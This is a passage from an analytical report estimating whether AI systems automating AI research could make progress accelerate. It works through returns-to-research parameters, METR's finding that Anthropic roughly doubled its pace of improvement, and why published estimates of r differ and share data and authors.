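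This estimate is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and a broader METR survey of technical workers found a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey by Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Research effort also includes experiments as well as labour, so it rises less than staff productivity does. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 0.03 log points per index point.

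Spending offers another way to estimate the middle term. If companies minimise their costs, the response of effort to capabilities equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, where γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. For the response to reach 0.087, running AI researchers would have to take up 29 to 58 per cent of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments, which is another sign that 9 per cent is too high. But the estimate of γ is rough, because it comes from two separate studies of different tasks and earlier models.

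Under the spending formula, the response should also rise as a company shifts its budget towards AI researchers, because each improvement in their quality then affects more of its research. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that this shift is happening quickly. With γ at 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold when AI labour took 51 per cent of research spending, but with γ at 0.15 it would fall just short even at 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the latest point may be worth more than the first.

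### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Two months later, METR published evidence from inside a laboratory in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers work from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

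METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
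| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Public models alone could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the trend.

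METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, which implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors influenced the first months of the acceleration, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it was starting to.

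Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up its competitors. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which modellers need to calibrate r and σ. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

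Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

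The meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the baseline. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it mostly reflects the faster pace that came with reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that this earlier acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. If the earlier acceleration (1.95-fold) and METR's estimate (1.9-fold) can be multiplied, Anthropic's progress is now about 3.7 times as fast as the general pace before April 2024.

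Two accelerations in three years also undermine the usual way of estimating r, because the ratio of growth rates understates r when progress is speeding up. With the necessary correction, the growth equation gives

r = g_A / g_R + (growth rate of g_A) / (β · g_R)

Suppose the pace of efficiency gains doubles within a year, so that its growth rate is 0.69, and that g_A averages 1.6, g_R is 2 and β is 0.5. The simple ratio g_A/g_R is then 0.8, but r is about 1.5. Modellers who apply the simple ratio to data from 2026 could therefore conclude that progress will fade when in fact it will accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues expect the ratio to fail in this way once feedback becomes strong, and plan to measure returns outside balanced growth.

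### Doubled progress and the 9 per cent figure

METR's result is consistent with the 9 per cent figure. The 9 per cent is the strength of one link in the feedback loop, whereas METR measured how fast capabilities grew while Anthropic was also adding staff and chips. A loop below the threshold can't sustain acceleration by itself, but it still amplifies growth from other inputs.

The amplification follows from the same equations. Let p be the product of the three terms. A gain in capabilities leads to a further gain p times as large, then to one p² times as large, and so on. If p stays constant and below 1, and the other inputs keep growing at their old rates, effective compute eventually grows faster by a factor of

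1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

With 0.087 log points per index point, p is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, and progress eventually becomes 2.3 times as fast. If the loop had started in February 2025, with efficiency growing by 1.10 log points a year and training compute by 1.50, progress would have been 2.1 times as fast by October 2026 with λ at 1, and 1.6 times as fast with λ at 0.5. A 9 per cent response per index point is therefore enough to produce roughly the acceleration METR found.

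In reverse, the calculation gives a p of 0.41, or 0.063 log points per index point, for a lasting speed-up of 1.7 from AI. Even the top of METR's range, a speed-up of 3 due entirely to AI, implies a p of only 0.67. But these estimates assume that the pace has settled. If it is still rising, p could already be above 1, and the doubling would only be the pace reached by October. One year of data isn't enough to tell which is true. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

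Researchers themselves must have become much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, works backwards from METR's result. Training compute did not grow faster, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments have equal weight, labour must rise by the square of that, 4- to 9-fold. Months of faster progress have also used up easy improvements, so Cotra puts the necessary gain at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

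A tenfold gain leads to a similar value for the middle term as the survey's fourfold gain. With equal weights, it raises research effort 3.2-fold. The models that produced this gain are presumably at least 16 index points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average response is at most 0.072 log points per index point, which is still less than half the threshold.

Some of the acceleration may have come from experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Anthropic expanded its experimental compute in step with the gain from AI, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as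 the cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be 1.45 and the implied response only 0.048. The rest of the gain would depend on adding compute, so it would not continue on a fixed stock of chips.

The assessment is evidence against forecasts that expected less from AI. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

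### Whether agents run out of ideas sooner

All these calculations treat AI labour as additional human labour. METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, published in July 2026, suggests that the returns to the two may differ. It defines an "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and AI agents achieve the same improvement. Suppose, for example, that agents quickly make training 3 per cent faster and then get stuck, while people need $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The expenditure horizon would be $7,500, with agents better value below that budget and people better value above it.

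Cunningham, who led the study, and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first. Returns then diminished much faster than those from spending on people, and performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Similarly, in the apple-picking model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, agents soon exhaust the easy improvements, and further searching yields almost nothing. In the Jones equation, this would mean that λ is lower for AI labour than for people and falls as a company runs more agents.

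That would especially weaken one of the feedback loops. Capable models can find ways to run models with less compute, so the same chips support more AI researchers, which then look for better training methods. This loop adds to the main one, and together they could exceed the threshold even if neither would alone. If additional agents find nothing new, this loop disappears, and only gains in the quality of AI researchers still contribute.

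The evidence from NanoGPT is weak because the agents' curve comes from a single run, the human costs come from interviews with contributors, and the task is to speed up the training of one small model that people had already spent a long time optimising. The study also measures the effect of buying more of the same AI labour, whereas a feedback loop would supply better agents each time around, and these might find improvements that the previous ones missed. OpenAI's spending is indirect evidence that extra agents are useful. A company that minimises its costs would not devote 100 times as large a share of its research compute to coding agents if it expected the extra agents to achieve nothing, although its expectations could be wrong.

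Even very productive agents could cause only a temporary spurt of progress if they help with just part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training run with two processes that each use half the compute, where AI can improve only one. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and however much it improves, the run can't become more than twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in running models more efficiently, and less in designing new architectures.

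Benchmarks might not reveal such a limit. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where agents can most easily check their own work. These capabilities could accelerate while those that matter for the wider economy, or for finding major new ideas, do not.

### Applying the older record

The case for still using older data is that the difficulty of finding the next improvement depends largely on which improvements researchers have already found, whether people or AI systems are looking. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, so for consistency they paired it with growth in effort from before coding agents became important. Putting OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the denominator would have mixed effort from 2026 with results from earlier years and made r too low.

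Chan and colleagues show that if the older returns persist and nothing else holds back research after full automation, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. This assumes that r stays between 1.2 and 1.9, the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and averages about 1.4. With the same λ, the speedup takes 27 months if r is 1.2 and 11 months if r is 1.9.

They have several reservations about the estimates behind this calculation:

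- Existing estimates of r concern the efficiency of training models, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar for the efficiency of running them.
- Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, which may make r too high for a fixed stock of chips.
- Most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tools, which would make r too low.
- If many mediocre researchers cannot replace one exceptional one, more capable AI could add more to research than a count of researchers implies.

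These errors do not all point in the same direction, and Chan and colleagues do not try to estimate their net effect.

A further concern is that applying the research equations to automated research requires extrapolation. Economists have tested the equations against growth of a few per cent a year, with far smaller changes in the workforce than automation could bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the units of text that models process) a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models use about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. If models that cost the same to run could match expert researchers, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands.

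The older record can therefore help to estimate β, which describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, though only for the kinds of improvement that people have pursued. It is much weaker evidence about λ for AI labour, because copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, or coordinate better. If λ for AI labour were half the value for people and β stayed the same, r would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, and progress would slow down after full automation instead of becoming ten times faster.

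## Why the published estimates differ

Published values of r range from about 0.3 to 4, on both sides of the threshold at 1. The table compares the main ones.

| Source | r | Range | Field and years | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Is compute an input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | 1.25 | 0.8 to 5 | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | Training compute | Authors, weighted by salary | No |
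| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | Chess, from 2013 | Running time | Tests per day | Only through the tests |
| Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Computer vision, 2012 to 2022 | Training compute | Authors | No |
| Forethought | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 with hardware fixed | Several software fields, from 1997 | Mixed | Mostly authors | Held fixed afterwards |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, 2012 to 2022, adjusted | Value to research | Researchers | Held fixed afterwards |
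| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models | Training compute | Papers | No |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision | Training compute | Papers | No |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.96, or 0.32 with compute fixed | 0.23 to 0.40 with compute fixed | OpenAI, 2022 to 2025 | Training compute | Staff and compute | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | – | Language models, 2012 to 2023 for progress, later years for effort | Training compute | Staff and compute | Yes |
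| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Language models and vision, 2012 to 2025 | Half running cost, half training compute | Staff at leading laboratories | No |
| AI Futures Project | 0.79 | Above 1 in 38% of simulations | Frontier AI, mostly judged | Effective compute | Research taste | Held fixed |

Most of the ranges are 90 per cent intervals, but Tadepalli's is a 95 per cent interval, and Davidson and Houlden chose a range that extends a factor of three either way from their median. The AI Futures Model has no directly comparable r, so the table gives its nearest equivalent, m/β, calculated with Lifland's median parameters. The table omits Whitfill and Wu because they estimated σ rather than r.

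Similar values can also mean different things. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 and Ho and Whitfill's 1.26 are both based on computer vision, but only the 1.2 is adjusted for a fixed stock of chips and includes gains from better models as well as more efficient ones. Ho and Whitfill's own adjustment for fixed compute would lower their 1.26 to 0.42.

### Changing one input at a time

The rule r = g_A / g_R (efficiency growth divided by effort growth) shows how much each choice matters. The next table gives growth rates in log points per year.

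| Choice | Efficiency growth | Effort growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | | | |
| Only gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Gains in small training runs (1.5-fold a year) | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Gains in frontier training runs (2.5-fold a year) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Tripling every year | 1.10 | 0.86 | 1.28 |
| Tenfold every year | 2.30 | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| **Effort** | | | |
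| Staff across the whole sector | 1.10 | 0.21 | 5.2 |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 1.10 | 0.86 | 1.28 |
| Staff and compute | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Staff and compute, allowing for cheaper chips | 1.10 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| **Fixed compute** | | | |
| Staff and compute, with compute then held fixed | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.32 |

The efficiency growth rate changes r the most, by a factor of about 26 between the lowest and highest rates in the table. Most of that spread comes from the estimate of 0.09. Raising efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold only doubles r, a smaller effect than holding compute fixed.

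### Which gains in efficiency count

The three lowest efficiency rates all come from the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. The 0.09 covers only gains that are equally large at every scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the results, one of the other two rates covers all gains that help a small model, and the other covers all gains that help a frontier model. A modeller can therefore use the same set of experiments to justify an r anywhere from 0.10 to 1.07, depending on which gains they expect to continue on a fixed stock of chips.

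Some estimates are higher than tenfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would imply an r of about 4.7, but it measures how quickly later models match a level of capability that other models have already reached.

Researchers can disagree even about a single task. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI estimates 16 months. With the same measure of effort, Epoch AI's estimate gives an r about 1.8 times as high. OpenAI fixed one level of performance, whereas Epoch AI fitted a model of how performance depends on compute and data. Erdil and colleagues consider neither approach completely satisfactory, because no single number captures software efficiency, which varies by problem and scale.

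The averaging method also affects r. Replacing Tadepalli's weighted arithmetic mean of 0.92 with a geometric mean would give 0.71 and lower r from 1.07 to 0.83. Leaving out the 0.09 estimate would raise the arithmetic mean to 1.08 and r to 1.26. Tadepalli avoided the geometric mean, which averages logarithms, because the usual method also weights each estimate by its precision, and the 0.09 estimate has no published interval.

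### Whose effort counts

Counting compute as well as staff in research effort lowers r by a quarter, from 1.28 to 0.96, which is enough to cross the threshold. The faster compute grew, the larger the reduction. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.3 log points a year is the growth of OpenAI's spending on compute, but a dollar buys more compute each year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that measures of effort based on spending must be corrected for price changes. If FLOP per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, compute grows by about 1.6 log points a year and total effort by 1.35, and r falls to 0.81.

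Newer figures differ between companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Putting these rates into Ho and Whitfill's formula in place of 1.3, without the price correction, gives an r of 0.91 for Anthropic and 1.08 for OpenAI. Neither growth rate cleanly measures research effort, since total compute spending probably includes the cost of serving customers.

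The choice of whose work to count changes the estimate of r more than adding compute does. Staff numbers grow much more slowly across the sector than at the leading laboratories, so using sector-wide numbers raises r to 5.2. Counting the whole sector makes sense if the leading laboratories depend heavily on ideas from elsewhere, but counting only their own staff is better if outside ideas rarely work at frontier scale.

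### How much fixed compute matters

Some further evidence supports Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for research labour, which divides r by three when compute is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

With this reduction, r would reach 1 only if efficiency grew by 3 × 1.15 = 3.45 log points a year, or about 32-fold. Davidson and Houlden's much smaller reduction, of a quarter, would lower the staff-only value from 1.28 to 0.96.

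Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ allow an even wider range, from no reduction in the long run (σ at 2.58) to progress that fades regardless of r (σ near zero). Efficiency growth causes the largest differences in the published values of r, but whether r is the right number to look at depends on how compute is treated.

The estimates also agree less closely on a value near 1 once they all allow for fixed compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate falls from 1 to 0.33, and Tadepalli's falls to 0.27 if compute is also counted as an input. Davidson and Houlden's estimate stays at 1.2 because it already includes their own, smaller allowance.

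### Disputes about facts and about models

Some of these disagreements concern facts that AI companies could look up. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of how much compute developers have used to train models since 2024, so they cannot measure recent efficiency growth well. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers, and outsiders can't tell from total staff numbers how many employees do research.

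Estimates of research compute also differ. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of training, but a breakdown from OpenAI would settle the question.

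Other disagreements concern what the model should represent, and better records would not resolve them:

- A model of progress on a fixed stock of chips should exclude gains that came from larger training runs, while a model in which the chip supply keeps growing should include them.
- Epoch AI acknowledges that its vision data, which measure training efficiency, do not exactly match the running efficiency that the threshold requires. Tadepalli gives half the weight to running costs for this reason.
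- Davidson and Houlden count all better capabilities as extra AI researchers, whereas Tadepalli treats the ability to do new tasks separately.

Whether AI progress requires frontier-scale experiments falls between the two groups. It is a question of fact, but nobody has run the experiments that would answer it, so modellers have to choose an assumption. The same is true of whether researchers with a fixed supply of chips would find another invention as valuable as the transformer.

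### Shared data and shared authors

Nine of the central values in the first table lie between 0.79 and 1.44. The studies behind them are not independent, so their similarity is not the fairly strong evidence it would otherwise be.

Most of the published estimates use one or both of two Epoch AI measurements of progress. Erdil and colleagues' vision estimate, both Forethought papers, and Tadepalli's average use the nine-month doubling time for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both Forethought papers "draw heavily" on Erdil and colleagues' results. Cunningham and colleagues' tripling and another part of Tadepalli's average come from the 8.4-month doubling time for language models. Tadepalli also uses the uncertainty in that measurement for the 0.09 estimate. Ho and Whitfill's rate of 1.1 is close to the rate implied by the 8.4-month doubling time.

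Several estimates use the same measurement, so an error in it would move them together. Across the 95 per cent interval for the language-model figure, Cunningham and colleagues' r would fall from 1.68 to 0.53, and Ho and Whitfill's, before compute is fixed, from 1.61 to 0.51. Agreement between the two is therefore not evidence that the trend is right.

The effort data overlap as well. Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's staff numbers, as does Tadepalli. Erdil and colleagues take their counts from OpenAlex, a database of research papers, and so do Ho and Whitfill. The two papers' vision estimates, 1.44 and 1.26, also share a statistical method, and the main difference is that one counts authors and the other counts papers. Tadepalli's capability return, the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and the forecasts of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker all rely on METR's time horizons.

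Many of the same people appear repeatedly:

| Researcher | Work on the calibrations |
|---|---|
| Tamay Besiroglu | Effort data for Davidson's 2023 model; both Epoch AI measurements of progress; Erdil and colleagues; GATE |
| Ege Erdil | Both Epoch AI measurements of progress; Erdil and colleagues; GATE |
| Anson Ho | Language-model measurement; Erdil and colleagues; Ho and Whitfill |
| Parker Whitfill | Ho and Whitfill; Whitfill and Wu; time-horizon forecasts; Cunningham and colleagues |
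| Tom Davidson | The 2023 model; both Forethought papers; the 2026 model of linked sectors |
| Basil Halperin | The 2026 model of linked sectors; Cunningham and colleagues |

Tadepalli wrote alone but thanks Davidson, Cunningham and Wu for feedback. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and these researchers have still reached different conclusions. Ho helped produce the language-model measurement and later criticised its method, and Ho and Whitfill reached a much lower value than Davidson and Houlden. But researchers who work together are more likely to share assumptions, such as the Jones equation, and less likely to notice when one is wrong.

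Some of the values are also closer to 1 because of the researchers' judgement. Davidson halved the fitted value of 2.5, and Cunningham and colleagues assumed that effort had grown as fast as efficiency. Erdil and colleagues used a prior with a median of 1, which may have had the same effect on their estimate for linear programming, which is 1.08 compared with a simple ratio of 1.51.

Of the measurements of progress, those for chess and for the cost of running open-weight language models depend least on the two Epoch AI trends. Chess gives an r of 0.83. Dividing the running-cost estimate of 1.17 log points a year by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of 1.36.
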